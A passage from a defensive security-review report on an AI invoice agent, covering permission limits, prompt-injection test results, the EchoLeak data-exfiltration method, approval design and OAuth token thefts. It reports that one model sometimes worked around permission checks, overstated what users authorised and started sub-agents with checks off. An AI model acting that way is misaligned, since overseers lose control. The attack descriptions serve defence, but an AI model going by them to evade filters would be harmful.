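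In the main tests, though, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates in the table below therefore depend mostly on a model writing good rules. When people reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded on the one benchmark tested this way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that hostile text in a tool's output could lead an update to loosen them. Requiring approval for expansions protects against such loosening only if someone reads the requests.

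*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, in which a model predicts the permissions for a programming task before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. The prediction is based on the user's request and the names of the project's files. The surrounding software fixes these permissions as the upper limit and gives each sub-agent only some of them. For instance, a sub-agent that runs tests can't edit the program, so hostile text in the test results can't make it do so.

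The experiment compared separate permissions for each agent with three alternatives, in 75 runs each. With no limits, the attack succeeded in 47 runs. A fixed list of forbidden actions barely helped, with 46 successes, because the attacks relied on ordinary-looking actions that weren't on the list. Rules tailored to the task but shared by all the agents reduced the number to 33. With separate permissions for each agent, the attack succeeded in three runs, all through an instruction file that loads automatically.

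| System | Test | Attacks or excess permission | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope (Zhu and colleagues) | Model-written requests for ten real applications | No attack test. Scopes chosen by models permitted up to 2.19 times as many operations on average | 1–6% more time. Simulated users had to confirm 18–60% of requests |
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | Two benchmarks of hostile text in tool results | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the other | Task completion stayed about the same. 6% of rule changes on the first benchmark needed approval |
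| CapScope (Bouras and colleagues) | Five small Python repairs, 300 runs in all | Attacks succeeded in 3 of 75 runs, against 33–47 for the alternatives | 68 of 75 repairs, against 68–72. Average time of 316 seconds, against 140–194 |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. *AGENTCAP* makes one direct comparison, in which its system matched Progent's attack rate and completed more tasks. No attacks on the *AGENTCAP* system succeeded in either of the paper's tests with GPT-5.4.

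None of these tests involved an accounts department. They support the general approach of fixing permissions outside the model, and CapScope's results are a good argument for splitting the invoice agent so that the part that reads email has no access to the finance system. These controls wouldn't prevent the false drafts described earlier, because drafting is within the agent's permissions. Surapani and colleagues also want such systems judged on wrongly refused actions, the burden on users, delay, and how well they fit existing access systems and preserve audit records. There is little evidence on these measures, and a vendor that cites one of these systems should have figures for its own product.

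### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

To keep an agent's permissions narrow, someone has to know what the task needs, and for open-ended work often nobody does. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. Until the agent reads the email, nobody can tell whether it will need the calendar, Slack or neither. According to Noyan, companies typically deal with this by setting up an agent with every tool its role might need.

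An agent can start with little access and request more as needed. Zhou and Zhang suggest a first stage in which the agent may only explore its environment, followed by a plan that uses its existing access where possible and a separate request for anything else. OpenAI recommends that an agent pause when a task expands beyond its scope, and prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes short access leases tied to the current task. A fixed program checks these leases before any action takes effect.

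If an invoice referred to a contract the agent couldn't open, the agent could ask to read that one contract for 30 minutes. The approver should see the contract's name and the reason for the request, and the access should expire automatically. If a task regularly needs the same extra permission, the company can review it as a permanent permission. The worked review later in the report covers this.

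Time limits work less well for payments. At 30 payments an hour, even a ten-minute grant allows five, or $50,000. Each approval should therefore specify the supplier, amount and invoice, and be valid for only one payment.

The finance system also needs to check the grant when the money moves. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading order that the system authorises and queues. The agent's limit then falls, but a worker program treats the order as already approved and submits it anyway. A payment that waits overnight could also go out despite a lowered limit.

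When agents can ask for more access, users may see so many prompts that they stop reading them. At the upper end of MiniScope's simulation, users had to confirm more than half of their requests. But only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs came from a permission ceiling that was too narrow. In Progent's tests, rules that never changed after the first request still reduced attacks, because many of the tasks had clear goals. These tasks were small, and longer ones would probably need more exceptions.

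The objection is serious for a general research assistant but much weaker for the invoice agent, which does roughly the same job hundreds of times. A vendor that wants the clerk's full access because "every invoice is different" should be able to show with data from a pilot which permissions the agent used and how often.

### Privilege questions for the review

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Answer that should stop approval |
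|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do in each system once user rights, scopes and enforced rules are combined? | A completed calculation for every credential, and refusals from tests just outside each limit | The vendor can supply only a list of scopes, or a test edit to a supplier record succeeds |
| Which requested permissions does the agent's job not need? | A table that links each scope to a tool and each tool to a step in the task | The token can change or delete data in a "read-only" product, and the vendor can't remove the scope |
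| What is the most the agent could complete in an hour, or over a weekend, before someone else must decide? | The calculation, with the caps as configured in the finance system | There is no cap on the total, or nobody will accept the figure in writing |
| Do the caps hold when several agents share them or a payment times out? | A test with simultaneous payments, and one with a repeated invoice | The total goes over the cap, or the system pays the invoice twice |
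| Which of its permissions are harmful together? | A reviewed list of pairs, and a log of a blocked attempt | It can read private data and send it outside with no enforced limit on recipients, or change bank details and prepare payments |
| Can it approve anyone's access or payments, or influence whoever does? | A list of its approval rights, and of the people and agents that rely on text it writes | It can approve its own request, or another agent approves on the strength of its text alone |
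| How does it get extra access for an unexpected task, and when does that access end? | A log that shows the request, a person's approval, the expiry and a refused call afterwards | It holds broad access permanently "in case", or can approve its own expansion |

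## Questions about untrusted content and human approval

Even with its permissions narrowed, the invoice agent can read emails from strangers and draft payments. Its job requires both, so the reviewer has to ask what would limit the damage if an email misled the agent into misusing this access.

### Controls that depend on a model, and controls that don't

OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks. An enforced control, such as a payment threshold, blocks an action whatever the model outputs. An advisory check, such as a second model that reviews the agent's plan, can spot a problem and recommend human review. OpenAI advises companies never to rely on advisory checks alone to block actions that must not happen automatically.

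Vendors often use the word "guardrails" both for controls that still work when the agent is fooled and for controls that don't. To tell them apart, a reviewer can ask what each control would do if an email completely fooled the agent.

| Control | What it depends on | If an email fools the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training to resist hidden instructions | The agent's model | It has already failed |
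| An instruction such as "never change bank details" | The agent's model | The agent may ignore it |
| A classifier that checks incoming text or proposed actions | Usually another model | It may catch the attack or miss it |
| A payment limit | The finance system | It still holds |
| A list of permitted destinations | The network or mail system | It still holds, for the routes it covers |
| Approval by a person | The finance system, which holds the payment, and the person | The payment waits, but the person may approve it |

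Model-based controls are still worth having because they reduce how often the other controls are needed. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect input controls, including prompt-injection filters, to only "partially mitigate" common risks. In a March letter to NIST, Anthropic (2026) warns that a classifier tuned to one attack pattern will miss others.

A filter can also check at the wrong time. Suppose a hostile email gets past the filter and the agent saves a note that a supplier has changed banks. Weeks later the agent uses the note to draft a payment, and the filter has no new email to inspect. Anthropic calls this memory poisoning and adds that an agent can also corrupt its own memory by saving a mistake. The finance system will catch the error in either case if it compares the account number with the supplier's record at the time of payment.

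Many respondents to NIST's request for information agree that the model shouldn't be the last line of defence. TPI found that Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others want at least one enforcement layer outside the model that applies fixed rules. Some respondents cited research in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past it more than 90% of the time. CrowdStrike may have a commercial interest in this view because it sells security products, but Anthropic, which sells models, told NIST much the same thing, that no model will ever be perfectly robust.

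### What the 2026 tests measured

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, contains unusually detailed results on how often an attacker could get an agent to follow instructions hidden in content it was reading. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the benchmark and supplied the automated attacker for the tests of coding and computer use (operating programs through their screens).

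| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker's freedom | Attempts per scenario | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 37 scenarios | Replays attacks from a fixed set of 1,804 | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Trained on these scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
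| Coding, stronger attacker | Trained for longer, on more varied attacks | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Optimised on these scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | Reuses attacks built against an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

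The fixed attacks came from public red-teaming competitions, in which people try to break a system to expose its weaknesses. Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked against many models. Anthropic warns that a fixed set can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist known attacks but fall for new ones. Tests with the trained attackers overstate the risk, because these attackers practised on the test scenarios, whereas a criminal usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with each attempt.

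The invoice agent would mostly work through mail and finance tools, so the benchmark's tool-use scenarios resemble it most closely. The attack success rate in those scenarios was 0.0% after 15 attempts. This is encouraging, but Anthropic reports no tool-use test with a trained attacker, and the results for coding got much worse when the attacker improved.

The coding results also depended on which model answered. A separate filter against cyber misuse rerouted many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in both coding tests was against that model. None succeeded in the 3,195 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. An invoice vendor might similarly switch models to save money or cope with an outage, so testing only its main model could miss the weakest part of the product.

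The choice of model matters at least as much. Among other developers' models on the same benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison and has an interest in the results, although Gray Swan ran the tests and Anthropic's models were tested without their injection-specific safeguards.

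A vendor could also get a flattering number by choosing which type of attack to report, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against one version, Sol. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files or other content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against the other two versions. The rates for hidden attacks are the relevant ones for an agent that reads suppliers' emails. They aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because the two companies used different attackers and scenarios.

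Results on a benchmark may not be comparable over time, even if its name stays the same. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8%, after an update to the benchmark added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. NIST's agent-hijacking test of January 2025 predates both models and is now useful mainly as history.

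### Why repeated attempts matter

In February 2026, Anthropic published success rates for single and repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against the model in a computer-use setting succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts.

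If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and didn't depend on the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be almost exactly 100%. The measured figure was lower because some scenarios are easy to attack, while in others the attack fails however often the attacker tries. A customer therefore can't calculate the repeated-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate, and should ask the vendor to measure both.

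A vendor can also report the same test as two very different success rates. With safeguards on, the first coding attacker succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios (45%). The per-attempt rate is more useful for assessing an attack that somebody tries once, and the per-scenario rate is more useful for assessing an attacker who can keep sending emails.

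Attackers can also spread their attempts across many targets. If the benchmark's single-attempt rate of 0.1% applied to the invoice agent, one email sent to 1,000 of the vendor's customers would succeed about once on average. The company might accept that risk if the worst likely result is a false draft, but it shouldn't if the agent can change bank details.

### Data that leaves through permitted access

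EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, shows how an agent can leak data without exceeding its permissions. Copilot answers employees' questions using the mail and files they can open. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and the employee didn't have to click on anything in it. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and put some of that material into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser would send the data out when it tried to load the image.

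Copilot was allowed to read everything it used. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions and restricted the sites from which images could load, but the researchers got past both. They got around the site restriction through a permitted Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses. A list of permitted destinations therefore protects data only if none of the services on it can pass that data on.

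Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers. A vendor that hosts an agent can usually fix a flaw just as quickly, but the customer depends on the vendor to do so and to report the problem. Payment approval wouldn't prevent this kind of leak, but the company can reduce the risk itself by showing the invoice agent's drafts as plain text, with no images or links that load automatically.

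### What the approver sees

For payments, approval can work well if the approver has enough information. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. "Invoice agent wants to use Finance" tells the approver almost nothing. An invented example of a better request is:

```
Pay:      Harrow Paper, $9,400.00
To:       account ending 4471, never used for this supplier before
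For:      invoice 20817, purchase order 6630, goods not yet received
Effect:   money leaves today and may not be recoverable
Source:   outside email, read by the invoice agent for the accounts clerk
```

The finance system should supply the account history and purchase-order details in the approval request. If the agent writes the whole request, a hostile email that misled the agent about the bank account could mislead the approver too.

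Stating the effect also helps when nobody is attacking the agent. In an example from Anthropic's letter, a user asks an agent to delete the past month's emails and those from a particular person. The user means emails that meet both conditions, but the agent takes it to mean emails that meet either. The user might well approve a request that repeated the user's wording, but would probably stop at one that gave the number of emails to be deleted.

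### Who decides when approval is needed

The agent shouldn't decide whether its own action needs approval. Anthropic points out that whether approval is needed often depends on facts unavailable to the model. For example, an ordinary-looking change of address might redirect a supplier's cheques.

A capable agent may also try to get around a permission check. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, a less restricted version of Fable 5.1, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases it started sub-agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. They are still a good reason to put the approval rule in the finance system, where the agent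 can't switch it off.

Agents can also help by asking for clarification when they are unsure. According to Anthropic's letter, Claude does this on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice as often as in the simplest ones. But Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always stop at the right moments. An agent misled by a hostile email may also fail to ask, because the email can make a payment look routine.

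Each approval should cover one action, as with the single-payment approvals described earlier, and should lapse if any detail changes. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a genuine payment and then change the account number. An "always allow" button has a similar problem, because someone who clicks it after a harmless request also approves requests nobody has seen yet.

### Whether people read what they approve

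An approver may stop reviewing requests carefully long before a serious attack arrives. Anthropic's letter describes "consent fatigue", in which users who see hundreds of actions in a session get used to clicking through the prompts. The argument is plausible, but the letter gives no figures for how often users accept requests. The permission studies discussed earlier don't provide them either, because MiniScope simulated its users and Progent's main tests approved every expansion automatically.

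An approver's acceptance rate would be hard to interpret. If the invoice agent prepares 200 drafts a week and one is false, a perfect approver accepts 99.5% of them, while someone who approves everything without looking accepts 100%. A manager who saw only those numbers would hardly notice the difference.

A better measure is how many false drafts the approvers catch. The company can add a few different ones to the queue, such as one with a new bank account and one with an invoice for goods that never arrived, and set the finance system to block payment on them. It should also record how long each decision takes. Someone who approves 40 payments in two minutes spends an average of three seconds on each, which isn't enough time to check an account number.

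Anthropic suggests doing some of the human review earlier, by having the user check a short plan before the agent starts. This suits long tasks with predictable steps. For invoices, though, the plan may be just "read new mail, match orders, prepare drafts", and the person who approves it hasn't yet seen the email that causes trouble. Plan review can reduce the number of approval prompts, but someone still has to check each risky payment.

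### When too many prompts make things worse

Strict approval rules can also drive staff away from the approved agent. OpenAI warns that users may turn to less governed alternatives when controls make legitimate work difficult. A clerk who has to approve every mailbox search might paste invoices into a personal chatbot account, where the company has no payment limit, log or contract. Anthropic says that a person who must approve every action might as well do the task themselves.

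Both companies sell agents and benefit when customers use them with fewer interruptions, and neither reports how many employees switch tools. But the problem is familiar enough from other security controls for a reviewer to take it seriously.

The best reply is to require approval only for consequential actions. TPI found support for this in several replies to NIST, including Docusign's example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. For the invoice agent, the company could set these rules:

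- the agent can search the mailbox, read purchase orders and save drafts without approval
- a person must approve every payment
- a second person must approve a payment to a new supplier or a changed bank account, after phoning a known number

If approvers still have too many payments to review, the finance system could release small ones automatically when the invoice, purchase order and delivery record all match and the bank account hasn't changed. The rule should use records that the agent can't edit, and the daily cap should still apply. This leaves some risk of small losses, but approvers would have more time for the payments that could cause large ones.

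Another option is to let a second model handle some approvals. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines filters on incoming content with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, and no browser attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded when it was on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but want a person to approve high-stakes ones as well. This seems right for the invoice agent. A second model could check whether a draft matches its invoice, but it shouldn't be the only check on a new bank account.

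When a control blocks an action, the user should learn which rule applied and how to request an exception. A user who sees only "action failed" has more reason to look for another tool.

### Tests the customer can run

A vendor's tests can't include the customer's own mailbox rules, finance system and approvers. The contract should therefore let the customer, or a tester it chooses, test the agent in a separate environment with invented suppliers. Sending hostile emails to the vendor's live service without written permission could breach its terms or affect other customers.

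The company needs many more attempts to test the model than to test a payment limit. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, according to the common statistical rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. But if the finance system refuses payments just over the limit through every available route, repeating the same request 100 times adds little information. A company with only a day for testing should therefore use most of it to test the enforced controls. It can start with the test described earlier, which sends harmful requests directly with the agent's credential.

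The tests should resemble ordinary work because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. The tester should place hostile text inside otherwise normal invoices and follow each attempt through to the finance system. OpenAI separates attempted actions from completed effects. If the agent tries to change a bank account and the system refuses, the report should record that the model failed and the control worked.

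Configuration errors can affect even professional tests. Gray Swan found that a changed default setting had turned on the model's extra reasoning step in some earlier runs whose results were labelled "without thinking". The vendor should therefore supply the exact settings with its results and confirm that customers get the same settings.

### Untrusted-content and approval questions for the review

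| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|---|
| Which controls still hold if an email completely fools the agent? | A list of controls with the system that enforces each, and refusals of harmful requests sent directly with the agent's credential | Only training, instructions or classifiers stand between an email and a payment |
| How often do hidden instructions succeed against the product as sold? | Dated results for every model it may use, with settings, scenarios, attempts, the attacker's freedom, and rates per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards | The vendor has no results for attacks hidden in content, or won't say which models it uses |
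| May the customer run its own tests? | A contract clause and a test environment with the same tools and settings | The vendor forbids testing and offers no independent results |
| How could data leave through permitted access, including links and images? | A list of outbound routes, with a blocked attempt for each | The agent reads confidential data and its answers can load outside content automatically |
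| What does the approver see, and where does the information come from? | The approval screen for a payment to a changed bank account | It omits the recipient, amount or effect, or relies only on the agent's summary |
| What decides that an action needs approval, and what does one approval cover? | The rule in the finance system, and a test that changes the account number after approval | The agent can skip the step, or the changed payment goes through |
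| Do approvers catch false requests without facing too many prompts? | Results from planted drafts, with the number of daily requests and the time spent on each | Approvers pass the false drafts, and no other control would stop the payment |

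## Questions about stored tokens, revocation and unreviewed access

A thief who copies the invoice agent's tokens can call the mail and finance systems directly, without having to mislead the agent. This bypasses the agent's instructions and the vendor's filters, so only limits that the mail and finance systems enforce would still apply.

### Why a stolen token is enough

The clerk entered a password and a second factor when approving the connection. Since then, the mail system has checked only the token. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A thief usually needs the vendor's application secret as well to use a stolen refresh token. But an intruder on the vendor's servers may find both, because the agent needs both each time it renews its access.

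Wes (2026), in *The account stealing your data may not be human*, warns that a delegated token can stay active after a company resets a user's password and second factor. A thief who holds the token may therefore still have access.

A vendor that serves many companies holds tokens for all of them, so one break-in can give an attacker access to hundreds of companies' systems. Attackers also collect tokens from individual computers. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes AI session tokens and API keys in the data that credential-stealing malware collects. Reviewers should therefore ask about tokens on laptops as well as servers.

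Vendors often answer questions about storage by saying they encrypt tokens. Encryption protects tokens on a stolen disk or backup, but the agent has to decrypt a token to use it, and an intruder who reaches the same system may be able to decrypt it too. In October 2026 an intruder at the hosting company Railway obtained and decrypted customers' stored variables, the settings in which customers often keep passwords and keys. In the company's incident report, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) wrote that at most about 100,000 workspaces were affected.

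Hashing, which turns a token into a fingerprint that nobody can reverse, is stronger but doesn't suit every token. Apify's *Security incident* (2026) records that the web-automation company began storing API tokens only as hashes after a break-in in November. That works for tokens that customers present to the vendor, because the vendor only has to recognise them. The invoice vendor can't hash the clerk's refresh token, because it has to send the original to the company's sign-in service.

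It is more useful to ask which people and programs can decrypt the tokens, and whether an alert goes off if one of them reads thousands at once. The vendor could also keep tokens in a separate service that makes calls for the agent and never releases the tokens. An intruder might misuse that service while inside, but would find it much harder to steal the tokens and use them later.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

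Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of them had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

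From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows queries the attacker used to count each type of record and then retrieve users and support cases. The attacker searched the results for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

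The harm could also reach companies that had never used Drift. Workday, one of the affected customers, urged its own customers to change any credentials they had shared with it in a support case.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially said that customers without the Salesforce connection, including those that had connected Drift only to their email, weren't affected. This was wrong, and the correction took several days. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had used other Drift tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

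Token theft caused this incident. The attacker didn't manipulate Drift's model, so customers couldn't have learned anything about this risk from good results in a prompt-injection test. Administrator approval wouldn't have helped either if a customer had deliberately connected Drift.

A useful review question would have been whether Salesforce would accept Drift's token from any internet address. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that somebody tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. Okta sells sign-in software, but other evidence supports its account. Of the 20 internet addresses that Larsen and colleagues linked to the attacker, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses. But restricting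 addresses wouldn't stop an intruder who works from the vendor's own servers, and Okta notes that many cloud products don't offer this control.

Customers could also have asked whether they needed each connection. Sophos (2025) used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, and says this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Its Secureworks business had removed Drift and all its integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

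It is harder to say which standard questions about the vendor's own security would have exposed the weakness. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* pointed out that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account or Drift's cloud systems. A later summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, mentions that the attacker used GitHub access tokens but doesn't explain how the attacker got them.

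In a similar theft in June 2026, attackers used OAuth tokens and a Salesforce connection to reach at least five security companies, according to *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026).

### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, never bought the AI product that led to its breach. The sequence of events below draws on the two companies' statements, Vercel (2026) and Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), and on the security company Trend Micro's account of the first infection.

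1. In June 2025 Context.ai released an office suite for consumers. Its AI agents could build documents and act in a user's other applications.
2. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.
3. In about February 2026, credential-stealing malware infected Context.ai.
4. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired investigators, informed one customer and closed the product.
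5. In April, with information from Vercel, Context.ai learned that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens too.
6. The attacker used that access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and through it the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' variables, except those that customers had marked as sensitive.
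7. Vercel disclosed the incident on 19 April and closed it on 16 October.

Token theft caused this breach too, and neither company reports that anyone manipulated a model. Yagub Rahimov, who runs Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that the attacker didn't need a password or a way around the second factor because the token was valid. Neither company explains in its statement how the attacker got from that token to control of the whole account.

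Context.ai says that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions. Context.ai has a reason to share the blame, but the employee evidently could make the grant. It would therefore have been useful in a review to ask Vercel's own administrators whether an employee could give an outside application access to work mail and files without approval.

Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, so it had no reason to send Context.ai a questionnaire and no contract that required Context.ai to notify it. Closing the product didn't solve the problem, because Google doesn't cancel an application's tokens when its servers shut down.

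### Thefts in late 2026

The closest later match with a detailed public timeline is a November break-in at Airbyte, whose software copies data between companies' systems. In *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, Tricot (2026) says an attacker got in through an MCP server with weak security controls and a tool for building connectors that could reach the internal network. The attacker read credentials that customers had stored with Airbyte. Airbyte confirmed or couldn't rule out that this happened to about 20% of its cloud customers.

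The attacker first reached the credentials at 6.20 p.m. Pacific time on 16 November. Airbyte declared a security incident at 10.36 p.m. and had shut down the whole service by 4.45 a.m. It contacted affected customers by email and phone until 1.01 p.m., but found evidence of further access two days later and had to contact more customers. On 25 November the attacker published altered copies of Airbyte's software that could send credentials to an outside server.

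Tricot believes that autonomous AI agents enabled this attack and others that month. The attackers may therefore have used the most advanced AI involved, but the customers lost ordinary stored credentials. Airbyte has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived, narrowly scoped ones. Customers who ran the product's data-moving component on their own infrastructure weren't affected, which supports keeping the invoice agent's tokens on the company's own infrastructure where the vendor allows it.

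On 4 December Voiceflow, a platform for building AI agents, warned of unauthorised access to customers' projects, which may have contained API credentials and other secrets. It recommended that customers replace these credentials and secrets. The status tracker Pingoru's copy of the notice, *Important Security Incident Notification* (2026), lists the incident as "Minor" and names only an analytics service as affected. A company that filters out minor outages could miss a notice like this, so the contract should name a person the vendor must contact.

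### Finding and limiting grants by employees

The example company could review the invoice vendor thoroughly and still have a dozen other agents that employees connected on their own. It can reduce that risk with consent settings, a list of permitted applications and an inventory of existing grants.

Administrator consent is the first setting to check. Microsoft's managed default already requires it for many mail and file permissions. Administrators also need to see the requested scopes and the reason for the request, since one careless approval may apply to the whole company.

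An application allow list blocks every application that the company hasn't approved. The list should match applications by identifier, since anyone can copy a name. A practical version lets employees use any application that asks only for their name and email address, and requires approval for any that asks for access to mail or files, or for permission to change anything. The company should set a deadline for approval decisions, because delays can lead staff to use unapproved tools.

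Neither setting removes access that employees granted earlier. A company that tightened its settings in 2026 could still have an agent with mailbox access from 2024. To find such access, it needs a grant inventory with, for each application:

- its identifier and publisher
- who approved it and which accounts it can reach
- its scopes
- when it last used its access
- who at the company is responsible for it

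Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that other companies could look for it. BeyondMachines' *Vercel Discloses Internal System Breach Following Third-Party OAuth Compromise* describes how an administrator can filter the application list in Google's Admin Console by that identifier and revoke access if the application appears. Administrators should review their inventory without waiting for a published identifier. They can sort it by scope, start with applications that can read all mail or files, and remove any that have gone unused for 90 days or that nobody will take responsibility for.

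The tools for this are improving. *Microsoft introduces security upgrades to tackle ShinyHunters* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Microsoft added visibility, detection and governance for OAuth applications in July, in response to a hacking group's attacks. But Google's list won't show a grant in Salesforce or the finance system, so the company needs an inventory from each system that issues tokens. None of these lists will show an API key that an employee pasted into a vendor's website, or an agent that works through the employee's own browser. To find those, the company has to check each system's list of keys and ask employees what they use.

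### What each act of revocation stops

"We've turned it off" could mean several different things when an agent misbehaves or its vendor reports a theft.

| Act | What it stops | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | New work by the vendor's software | A stolen copy of any token |
| Reset the clerk's password | New sign-ins with the old password | Tokens already issued, on some systems |
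| Cancel the refresh token | New access tokens from that grant | The current access token, until it expires |
| Invalidate the access token | Further requests with it, once the receiving system knows | API keys, service accounts and tokens that sub-agents obtained |
| Block the agent in the finance system | All requests that system can identify as the agent's | Access to mail, and requests that look like the clerk's own |

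The gap between the third and fourth rows comes from the way many systems check tokens. A signed access token contains its own expiry time and scopes, so the finance system can check it without contacting the sign-in service. This is fast, but the finance system will still accept an unexpired token if someone cancelled the grant two minutes ago. If it instead looks up each token with the sign-in service, it can refuse the next request after a cancellation, but each check takes longer and depends on that service.

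Tokens issued through token exchange need separate attention because the standard doesn't tie their lifetime to the original token's. If the matching agent got its own token this way, revoking the invoice agent's token may leave the matching agent's valid.

API keys take the most work to revoke. After the Drift theft, Salesloft invalidated OAuth tokens centrally by changing its application keys, but customers who had used API keys to connect Drift to other products had to revoke each key in those products. *Customer and Partner actions* (2026), published by the web-hosting company Acquia after a November incident, tells customers to delete old credentials permanently instead of only disabling them.

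In an emergency, the example company should start with the finance system, because money can leave through it. It should block the agent there and hold any pending payments, since revoking a token doesn't recall a payment the system has already accepted. It should then cancel the refresh token and the agent's other credentials before dealing with the vendor's software.

To measure how long revocation takes, the company can run a test program that uses the agent's token to read a dummy purchase order every ten seconds. Someone then revokes the agent's access, and the program records the time of the first refusal. The mail system needs its own test because revocation may take much more or less time there.

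### The cost of the remaining minutes

Suppose the company cancels the refresh token, but the invoice agent's access token stays valid for another 60 minutes. With the clerk's full access and the earlier rate of 30 payments an hour, the most it could still pay out is:

```
remaining lifetime × payment rate × payment limit
1 hour × 30 payments an hour × $10,000 = $300,000
```

The payment rate belongs in this calculation only if the finance system enforces it. If the agent is just slow, a thief with its token can make payments faster. At one payment a second, the same hour would allow 3,600 payments, or $36 million. A daily cap of $50,000 in the finance system would limit the loss to that amount per day, however fast the thief made payments.

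| Arrangement | Time a stolen access token still works | Most it could pay out |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | Up to 60 minutes | $300,000 |
| 10-minute token | Up to 10 minutes | $50,000 |
| 60-minute token with continuous access evaluation, if news of the revocation takes two minutes | About two minutes | $10,000 |
| 60-minute sender-bound token, if the thief lacks the key | None | Nothing |

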